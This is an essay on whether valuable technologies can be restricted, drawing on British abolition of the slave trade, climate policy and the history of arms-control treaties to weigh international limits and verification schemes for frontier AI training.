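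The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolishing the slave trade cost Britain little. He thought the sugar colonies had been in decline since American independence and survived only because Britain protected their market. By 1807 they were producing too much sugar, and Williams believed that this overproduction, more than the abolitionists' campaign, ended the trade. If he was right, the trade was marginal to Britain's economy by the time Britain abolished it.

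Seymour Drescher tested this claim against British trade statistics in *Econocide* (1977), so titled because he thought Britain had killed its own slave economy. According to a review essay in the New York Review of Books, trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07 and began its long decline only well after Parliament had banned the slave trade that supplied their labour. Britain had also just conquered fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana, and its navy controlled the sea routes, so a government that cared only about profit could have tried to monopolise the slave trade.

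Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's account of the decline as discredited, but later work has revived part of it. David Beck Ryden studied the planters' lobby in London. According to a review of his book in the German history journal sehepunkte (2009), sugar prices collapsed in 1806 because planters had produced too much, and the planters asked Parliament for subsidies. Lord Grenville, the prime minister, could then tell the House of Lords that more enslaved workers would only make the glut worse. This probably won over some peers, though the economic argument played little part in the House of Commons. Parliament acted when the trade looked less valuable than usual, but because the glut was temporary and the ban was permanent, it still gave up a trade with a profitable future.

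### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape added up Britain's losses from its campaign against the slave trade and estimate that they averaged 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy, courts and the 1830s payments to slave owners | 0.14% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself, including goods for slave traders | 0.55% |
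| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The rows actually add up to 1.95%. The 0.17% difference equals the figure for West African exports, so Kaufmann and Pape may already have counted those exports as part of the slave trade.

Business that British firms lost makes up most of the total, at about 1.32% of national income. This may overstate the loss, because a merchant who stops sending cloth to Jamaica can sell some of it elsewhere, and a ship that stops carrying sugar can carry timber. The article doesn't show the calculations behind its totals, so it is unclear whether they allow for this. Even if they don't, the cost still exceeds 1% of national income, and so counts as large, if at least two-fifths of the lost business had no good replacement.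 The estimate also leaves out some losses. The historian David Eltis argues that British consumers would probably have paid considerably less for coffee and cotton goods, as well as sugar, if the trade had continued freely.

About 5,000 British sailors, soldiers and officials also died, mostly of disease. Over the first 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

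Unlike Germans during the nuclear phase-out, the British could see much of what they were paying. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The clearest example is the price of sugar. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that kept out cheaper sugar grown by enslaved people in Cuba and Brazil cost British consumers £5–5.5 million a year. Kaufmann and Pape's figures imply a national income of roughly £355 million in the early 1830s, so consumers were paying about 1.5% of national income, although some of the money went to British planters.

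In 1846 Parliament gave in and equalised the sugar duties. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds that consumers gained considerably. But planters in Cuba and Brazil now had a larger market and bought more people to supply it. By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s. Until the American Civil War, British mills ran mainly on cotton picked by enslaved Americans, and sceptics can fairly point out that nobody in government tried to give it up. Abolition was therefore a partial restraint, because the British stopped trading in people and later stopped owning them but went on buying what enslaved people produced.

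### How Britain acted first

Most of the campaigners were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of a wider corruption of English life, and many feared that God would punish the nation for it. In 1791–92 they and their allies collected about 390,000 signatures, equivalent to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. But few signatories could vote, and only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to the cause.

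Kaufmann and Pape attribute the abolitionists' success to a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups of politicians vote for each other's favourite measures. Here, politicians who cared little about slavery adopted the abolitionists' cause to gain legitimacy or votes. Conservatives in 1807 needed to look responsive to the public, and abolition threatened them less than extending the right to vote would have. The slave interest was rich, but it could count on only 20 to 36 votes in the Commons. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters while the two main parties were usually 4 to 16 percentage points apart, so neither party could risk offending them. In 1841, a government lost power because it tried to admit slave-grown sugar.

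Security mattered too. Parliament repeatedly rejected abolition in the 1790s, when conservatives associated it with the French Revolution. By 1807 Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, which made abolition look patriotic, and the Royal Navy had destroyed the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar.

### How it pressed its rivals

British abolitionists expected other countries to ban the slave trade too, and many formally did. But slavers sailed under the flag of a country that didn't let the Royal Navy search its ships. Britain spent decades negotiating for search rights and increased its West African patrol from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who find that the patrols took up more than 14% of the navy's ships at their peak. The navy captured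 about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Gwee and Tan also studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols, and found that members' moral convictions explained support for keeping them better than economic interest did.

The patrols had only a modest effect. Eltis estimates that slavers brought about 2.25 million Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1860, and would have brought 290,000 more without British pressure, a reduction of about 11%. The decisive change came in 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce a ban. Cuba, the last large market, followed in 1867.

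Britain could use force against Brazil, but not against its stronger rivals. Britain had to suspend an agreement with France in 1845 because the French were angry about searches of their ships, and the United States refused mutual searches until 1862, during its civil war. A leading state that gives something up can't expect its example to persuade others, and it may be able to pressure only weak countries into following.

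### Why this was not a technology race

Sugar made Britain's competitors richer, but it could not make Cuba or Brazil a threat to the Royal Navy. Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence that British ministers worried about gains by such weak countries. Governments deciding whether to restrict frontier AI would worry a great deal about a rival's gains, because they expect it to bring military power. The benefits of the slave trade were also familiar, so Parliament did not have to consider whether a few more years of trading would lead to a major discovery.

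The reasons for restraint also differ. Most of the people the slave trade harmed had no vote and lived far from Britain, so abolition required voters to make sacrifices for other people's freedom. Voters who feared that AI could kill them would support a restriction out of self-interest.

American slaveholders had far more wealth and political power than the British planters, and the United States gave up slavery only after a civil war. This supports the weaker version of the sceptics' claim, that something becomes harder to restrict as it becomes more central to an economy. But because the slaveholders had more political power as well as more wealth, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difficulty came from slavery's economic value and how much from their power.

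### Fossil fuels in the latest data

No government has tried to give up fossil fuels all at once, and for good reason, since they supplied 86.2% of the world's energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). That share was a record low, but it had already fallen to 91% by 1986, mainly because of nuclear power. The world also used more energy each year, so a smaller share could still mean more fuel. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports from the Energy Institute's annual statistics that oil consumption rose 1.3% in 2025 to 103 million barrels a day.

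The 86.2% somewhat overstates the dependence because it is a share of the energy that goes into the system, including the heat that engines and power stations waste. A coal plant may burn three units of fuel to produce one unit of electricity, and the statistics count all three, but they count only one for a solar farm that produces the same electricity. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* notes that an electric car needs less than a third as much energy as a petrol car. Replacing fossil fuels would therefore take much less clean energy than the fossil energy now counted.

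Carbon dioxide emissions don't have this problem. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions may not fall at all. Oil accounts for much of the projected drop, probably because the war in Iran disrupted supply. In *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026), Katz-Rosene expects total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, to set a record. Fossil emissions are about 70% higher than in 1990, two years before governments signed the first climate treaty.

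### What climate policy has changed

Emissions might have risen faster without climate policy, so these totals don't show that it has failed. Researchers estimate its effect by comparing places or industries that had a policy with similar ones that did not. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin calculated in 2020 that the European Union's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories hold a permit for each tonne they emit, prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's emissions. In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and markets and found emissions reductions of 5–21%, or 4–15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

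Governments have achieved more where another fuel was available. Coal supplied about two-fifths of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. Marion Leroutier estimated in 2022 that a British carbon tax had cut emissions from power generation by 20–26% a year, on average, between 2013 and 2017. Generators could switch to existing gas plants, and wind farms later replaced much of the remaining coal power. Airlines and steelmakers have no alternative that is as easy to adopt, and governments have mostly been less strict with them.

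Climate policy so far fits premise 1 as a tendency. Governments have restricted fossil fuels most where their citizens lost least. They have rarely accepted a large loss to leave a fuel in the ground when it had no comparable replacement.

### Did subsidies make fossil fuels easier to give up?

Drago thinks the energy transition shows that people can steer technology. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments and investors funded renewable energy until it could compete. On this account, people can make an economy less reliant on a central good by deliberately developing a substitute. Drago wants AI developers to take the same approach by building tools that help workers compete with systems designed to replace them.

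The history of solar power mostly supports this. The cost of solar panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed roughly 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, which gave companies a reason to build bigger factories and pay for research. Starting in 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. Government-funded research explains part of the rest. Wind power developed similarly, with early support from Denmark and California.

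Batteries fit this pattern less well. Electronics companies developed lithium-ion batteries for camcorders, phones and laptops, and subsidies for electric cars came later. Policy helped make batteries cheap, but it built on an existing market for them in consumer electronics.

Drago is less accurate about how far the world has moved away from fossil fuels. Renewables provide about a third of the world's electricity, or a little over two-fifths with nuclear power included, not close to half as Drago claims. They make up nearly half of the world's generating *capacity*, but solar panels and wind turbines produce their full output only part of the time. Solar power grew by 30% in 2025 but provided only 8.7% of electricity, according to MarketScale's *Solar hit 8.7% of global power in 2025* (2026). Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy that homes, vehicles and factories use.

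Clean technology is now growing fast enough to slow the increase in fossil fuels, but not to reverse it reliably. The Global Carbon Budget finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. If demand grows by 1.7% a year, as it did in 2025, the remaining third is

1.7% × ⅓ ≈ 0.6%

of the world's energy supply, and much of that comes from fossil fuels. A cheap substitute also doesn't oblige anyone to stop using the original. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) describes China as installing renewables on an unprecedented scale while stockpiling fossil fuels as insurance.

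Subsidies have thus done more to reduce what society would lose by restricting fossil fuels than to reduce their use. This still matters because a government could now phase out coal power at a far lower cost than in 1990. Countries that import their fuel may even gain from the switch, since solar power doesn't depend on fuel shipments that a war in the Gulf could interrupt.

### What the two cases mean for the objection

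The slave trade is the better counterexample to premise 1. Even if Kaufmann and Pape's figure is somewhat too high, Britain accepted a far greater loss than any expected from banning blinding lasers or CFCs, and many voters knew they were paying. A sceptic can reply, as Barnett and colleagues might, that the trade did not offer a "quick, overwhelming" advantage. This is reasonable, but it changes the objection. The obstacle to restricting AI would then be the speed of its benefits and the power it gives rivals, not simply its economic value.

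Fossil fuels give sceptics more support, since three decades of promises have not produced a lasting fall in worldwide use. But the sceptics' objection wrongly treats a technology's value as fixed. Governments helped to create the substitutes that now make restricting fossil fuels affordable. Doing the same for frontier AI would depend on safer systems providing most of the same benefits. Climate change became dangerous long after industrialisation began, which left time to develop alternatives, but Drago admits that the time may be short for AI.

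Both efforts were slow. British abolitionists organised nationally in 1787 and won a ban on the British slave trade twenty years later, but the Atlantic trade continued for another sixty years. Governments began funding solar power on a large scale in the 1970s, and it took about four decades to become competitive with fossil fuels in much of the world. The British ban did take effect quickly once Parliament had passed it. The last legal slave ships had to reach the West Indies by March 1808, barely a year after the vote. Most of the delay in ending the trade came from building a majority at home and then getting other countries to comply.

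## Military power: is value the obstacle, or inspection?

A government that gives up a weapon may lose a war to a rival that keeps it, whereas giving up the slave trade did not expose Britain to attack. If a technology's value ever makes restraint impossible, it should for military technology.

Governments rarely limit their weapons by agreement. In 2016 they spent about 2.2% of world output on their armed forces, most of it free of any agreed limit, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). One explanation is the sceptics' premise 1, that governments keep what is useful to them. Coe and Vaynman instead think that rivals would often benefit from a limit but can't check each other's compliance without exposing military secrets.

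If inspection is the obstacle to restricting AI, engineers might remove some of it by inventing ways to check a data centre without seeing what it is computing. Such inventions would help much less if the obstacle is that governments want the technology too much to restrict it.

### Why an innocent government might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't agree to stop arms races, even though these often leave both sides poorer and no safer. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain it, because a government could prove its honesty by opening its bases and factories to inspectors. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as weak defences. A workable agreement must therefore let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not enough to gain a military advantage.

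Part of their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit the cheating side loses if the agreement collapses, *G* is the advantage of having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the programme. In the model, a successful programme also ends the agreement, because the other side then learns of the weapon.

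Suppose λ is 20%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If the weapon is worth 20, a 12.5% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but if it is worth 40, the chance must be at least 62.5%. A more valuable weapon therefore requires much closer monitoring, which exposes more secrets. The two explanations overlap, because a weapon's value can prevent an agreement by making the necessary inspections too intrusive.

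Iraq shows how dangerous inspection can be for the government being inspected. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, although he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

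### Two features that make a weapon hard to limit

Almost every military technology is related to a civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of this relationship determine how hard a technology is to limit.

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell the military uses of a technology from the civilian ones. It depends on how the two versions look, how manufacturers make them, where their owners deploy them and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and thick armour, but someone can turn a civilian pickup truck into a weapon by bolting a machine gun to the back. Inspectors need to get closer when the two versions are harder to tell apart.

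Integration is how widely armies and civilian businesses use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more a country risks by letting inspectors in, because they could learn about things they didn't come to inspect. A visit to a uranium plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory could reveal trade secrets and weaknesses in many other drones.

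Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that governments have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian versions | Uses | Expected difficulty | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | Little | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Hard to tell apart | Few | Inspectors must get close but learn little else | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on three |
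| Easy to tell apart | Many | Inspectors would see other secrets, but may not need to get close | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Agreements on many |
| Hard to tell apart | Many | Inspectors must get close and would see other secrets | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

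Usefulness alone can't explain which technologies escape limits, because governments have agreed to limit warships, aircraft and artillery, which are among the most useful weapons that militaries have. In eight of the sixteen episodes in that category, they did so without inspections and relied on their own spies and satellites. For other weapons, they allowed only restricted inspections. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, limited when and where inspectors could go.

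But an agreement can exist without anyone giving up much. Some of the agreements in the study only capped the number of weapons in one area, such as the Korean Peninsula after the 1953 armistice. Victors imposed others on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe also rate each feature only as high or low, and judge for themselves whether it shaped the negotiations. Five episodes are too few to establish that agreement is impossible.

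The study also leaves out technologies that are neither weapons nor carriers of weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix lists twelve examples, including electricity, railways, combustion engines, semiconductors and high-performance computers. They would class ten of the twelve as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and they know of no serious attempt to limit any of the twelve by international agreement. Including these technologies would have exaggerated the theory's success, because governments had little to gain by restraining electricity.

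The exclusion is sensible, but it removes the technologies most like frontier AI. Several of them are economically central, and none is a weapon in itself. The study therefore can't show whether governments could agree to limit such a technology. It doesn't support the sceptics' premise 3 either, since nobody tried to limit electricity, for example, and failed.

### Missiles and satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over rockets and satellites for decades while both technologies changed. Their negotiations are a better test because the rivals stayed the same.

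In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing the number of long-range missiles each had. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still stood on open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two sides agreed in the SALT I talks to freeze the number of missile launchers each had.

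Long-range missiles were no less useful in 1972 than in 1964, which supports the inspection explanation. But American satellites had improved, and Coe and Vaynman give this more weight than the change in the rockets. The Soviet Union had also caught up by 1972. In 1964 it had far fewer missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have kept it behind.

Satellites became harder to limit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspectors, because American intelligence was confident it could spot such weapons. In the 1970s spacecraft took on many more tasks, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks between the superpowers on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted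 that the Shuttle was not a weapon but couldn't find a way for the Soviets to check this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing sensitive information.

In June 1979, while the talks on satellites were making no progress, the same two governments signed SALT II, another treaty on long-range missiles. General hostility therefore can't explain why they agreed on missiles but not on satellites. But value could explain part of the difference, because a ban that was simple to verify would have had to cover useful civilian spacecraft, including the Shuttle.

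Governments have sometimes accepted that kind of loss. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was mainly about nuclear missiles, but it eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty. Scharre and Lamberth note that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because a missile is easier to observe than the warhead inside it.

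The inspectors still had one difficult job, telling the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the two looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a device that told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Soviet domestic politics may also have made agreement easier. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Vaynman argues in a recent book that the uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

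### Battleships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which most admirals and politicians still considered the core of national power. The First World War had raised doubts about them, because German submarines did more damage to Britain than German battleships did. But Britain, Japan and the United States were all planning to build more. At the opening of the Washington conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries stop building battleships and scrap 66 they had already built or planned.

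After three months of bargaining, five countries agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to EBSCO, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for a mutual promise not to strengthen island bases in much of the Pacific. An American fleet would then have had to cross the ocean without strong forward bases, which improved Japan's chances in a war.

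The treaty had no inspectors and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any large violation. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the failure to limit armies and air forces in the same period. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limiting air forces would have required close inspection. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt that Britain could protect it.

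The governments did give up something valuable, but they did so together. The American, British and Japanese navies all lost battleships, so the balance between their fleets changed much less than the number of ships. Taxpayers in all five countries saved money.

Navies then turned to ships that the treaty restricted less, especially cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit the number of cruisers, but the London Naval Treaty did so in 1930. It allowed Japan nearly 70% as much tonnage as the United States in smaller ships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. This compromise infuriated many Japanese naval officers. Soon after Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi got the treaty approved, a gunman shot him, and he later died of his wounds.

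Japan renounced the Washington treaty in 1934, demanded a fleet as large as the American or British one, and walked out of a new conference in January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties puts much of the blame on Japan's admirals, but it also describes how governments had come to treat fleet size as a measure of national status. In the early 1920s politicians had thought that cutting military spending would make their countries richer, but by the mid-1930s many thought that building ships would revive the economy. American and British leaders also expected to win an arms race.

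Battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as they had been in 1922, so difficulty with inspection doesn't explain the naval treaty's collapse. Some governments wanted more ships than before, and the others cared less about preventing an arms race. Ease of inspection better predicts which weapons governments will agree to limit than how long the limits will last. Still, the naval limits held for about fourteen years.

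### The countries that did not build the bomb

Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the "true test". Several countries built them, but many more did not. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that at least 40 countries knew how to make them. So about 30 countries could probably have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, or at least not to keep them. South Africa, for example, built six and dismantled them.

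Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so observing it from outside is not enough to tell which it is doing. Vaynman and Volpe think governments accepted these inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but this worry was limited to the nuclear industry.

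The value explanation also fits much of this record. West Germany and Japan relied on American nuclear weapons for protection, so a bomb of their own would have added less to their security. South Korea and Taiwan ended their programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which also protected them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four had dangerous enemies and no protector they fully trusted. Countries were therefore more likely to build the bomb when they lacked a good substitute for it. Sweden is a partial exception, since it had no formal alliance but still abandoned its programme in the 1960s.

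Nuclear nonproliferation is the best evidence that governments can hold back from a weapon of enormous military value. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep theirs, and the two superpowers pressed other countries not to build their own. A similar arrangement for AI might stop smaller countries from building frontier models while the United States and China continued. That wouldn't help if those two countries would build the most dangerous models.

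### What happens when a weapon becomes more valuable

Two recent setbacks suggest that governments abandon limits on a weapon when they come to want it more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Both sides had used its detailed inspection rules for years. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russia suspended its part in the checks in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

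The treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) points out that this left the two countries without a joint limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

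China has little reason to accept. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for talks on limiting weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

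New START expired even though the United States and Russia knew how to verify compliance. China's growing arsenal had given American planners a reason to value extra warheads more than they did in 2010, when they mainly had to consider Russia. But the war in Ukraine had also destroyed much of the trust between Russia and the United States, so the value of extra warheads only partly explains why the treaty expired.

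The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are clearer evidence. More than 160 countries had joined the 1997 treaty, which bans mines that explode when a person steps on them. It relies on members' reports and has no regular inspections. After Russia invaded Ukraine, governments near Russia decided that minefields could slow an attack on them too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership.

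Landmines had not become harder to inspect. The countries that left were those that expected to need mines, as premise 1 would predict, while most members far from Russia stayed. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty too. Governments are therefore more likely to abandon restraint when a weapon becomes more valuable to them, but they are not certain to.

### Weighing usefulness against horror

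Scharre and Lamberth reject the idea that governments can never ban a valuable weapon. In their account, both a weapon's military value and the difficulty of inspection can be obstacles, because a limit has to be desirable and feasible. Whether it is desirable depends on how governments weigh the weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing, or a tendency to destabilise politics or provoke war. For a limit to be feasible, governments need a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, soldiers have to be able to respect it in practice, and each side needs some way to check on the others. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

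A weapon's military value usually matters most in whether countries will restrict it. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, yet the countries that have them keep them because they are uniquely powerful. But other factors must matter too, because armies would otherwise use gas far more often.

Fear of retaliation often explains why armies don't use weapons such as poison gas. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against armies that could reply in kind. The threat of retaliation works well to deter the use of a weapon that an army can keep in reserve. It is less useful for preventing the development of AI, because a rival could respond to a secret training project only by building a similar model or punishing the developer in some other way.

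An older case shows how much a weapons restriction depends on rivals. Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the late sixteenth century, including in an invasion of Korea. After Tokugawa Ieyasu united the country in 1603, his government brought the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salaries and ordered very few guns. In some years in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries it ordered only 250 to 300 small guns, in a country with about half a million samurai. Scharre and Lamberth call this one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever. They may overstate its success, since the historian David Howell has shown that Japanese farmers kept many guns to scare animals away from their crops.

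Still, Japan let its military firearms fall far behind Europe's for about 250 years. Its rulers could neglect such a valuable weapon because they faced no serious foreign threat and had reason to keep guns from rebels at home. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with cannon firing 64-pound shot. The guns guarding Tokyo Bay were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The old government fell within fifteen years, and its successor, now facing foreign rivals, rapidly built a modern army.

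### Could inspectors check a limit on AI?

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail. A military AI system may look exactly like a civilian one, with the difference deep in its software, so inspectors would need to examine the software closely. But armies and companies are likely to use AI for so many purposes that close inspection could expose secrets about their other activities. AI would then have both of the features that made satellites so hard to limit. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments agree on how to behave instead of what to build. They admit that this has a serious drawback, since a rival could respond only after someone had broken the rules and done the damage.

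Fujimoto and Benz say that inspectors have no AI equivalent of the neutron detector, because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model will do something harmful. Scharre and Lamberth add that a government could change a system's software as soon as the inspectors left, which is much easier than building a hidden missile.

These objections apply mainly to finished AI systems. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, considers the computing used to train them. He points out that a large training cluster is a visible industrial site. It contains thousands of advanced chips, uses a great deal of power, and needs cooling equipment and parts from a concentrated supply chain. Using Vaynman and Volpe's two features, he places such a cluster somewhere between a missile silo, which satellites can see, and a biotechnology plant, whose purpose is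 hard to determine even from inside.

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. Both could continue training, but each would have warning of what the other was building. Advocates of a limit want more than this, but it may be easier to agree on.

A limit on every large training run, civilian or military, would avoid part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection. Inspectors have to tell military from civilian uses only if a treaty permits the civilian ones. If it restricts both, they need only measure how much computation a run uses, although they must still distinguish training from a data centre's other work. The 1987 missile treaty similarly banned non-nuclear missiles along with nuclear ones. But giving up non-nuclear missiles was a small loss, whereas a limit on all large training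 runs would also deprive people of the civilian benefits of better models.

Daley warns that monitoring would still help spies. Records of chip use could show how quickly a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival might learn more from the same records years later, with better AI to analyse them. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal whether a developer is complying and as little else as possible. Researchers have tried methods of this kind on a few narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work against a determined government.

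Better technology wouldn't settle how much checking is enough, either. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

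Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, and thinks each side's response could make it worse. A government that fears espionage will release less information. Opponents of the agreement will then say that nobody can be sure of compliance and demand more access, which will increase the fear of espionage. Monitors would also have to detect a forbidden training run before the developer had finished and copied the model.

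Even perfect monitoring wouldn't give a government a reason to accept a limit. Daley's proposal assumes that neither country expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. If the leading country expects its advantage to be decisive, it has no reason to take part, because giving its rival an early warning would only help the rival catch up. The country that is behind may welcome monitoring for the same reason. Visible data centres may make it possible to check a limit on AI, but whether the leader wants one depends on how much it expects to gain by staying ahead.

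## How central frontier AI is, and how much of it a restriction would remove

The sceptics' fourth premise is that a country that gave up frontier AI would lose something large that nothing else can replace. Much of the evidence people offer for this premise shows how much companies spend on AI rather than how much AI is worth.

### What the spending measures

In February 2026, the investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $646 billion that year on data centres and other equipment, about 2% of American output (Fortune, 2026). By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion.

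Investment on this scale raises GDP while it lasts. The US government first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers and related equipment growing at 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). It later raised its estimate of economic growth to 4.3%, partly because AI construction and software investment had been stronger than it first thought (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

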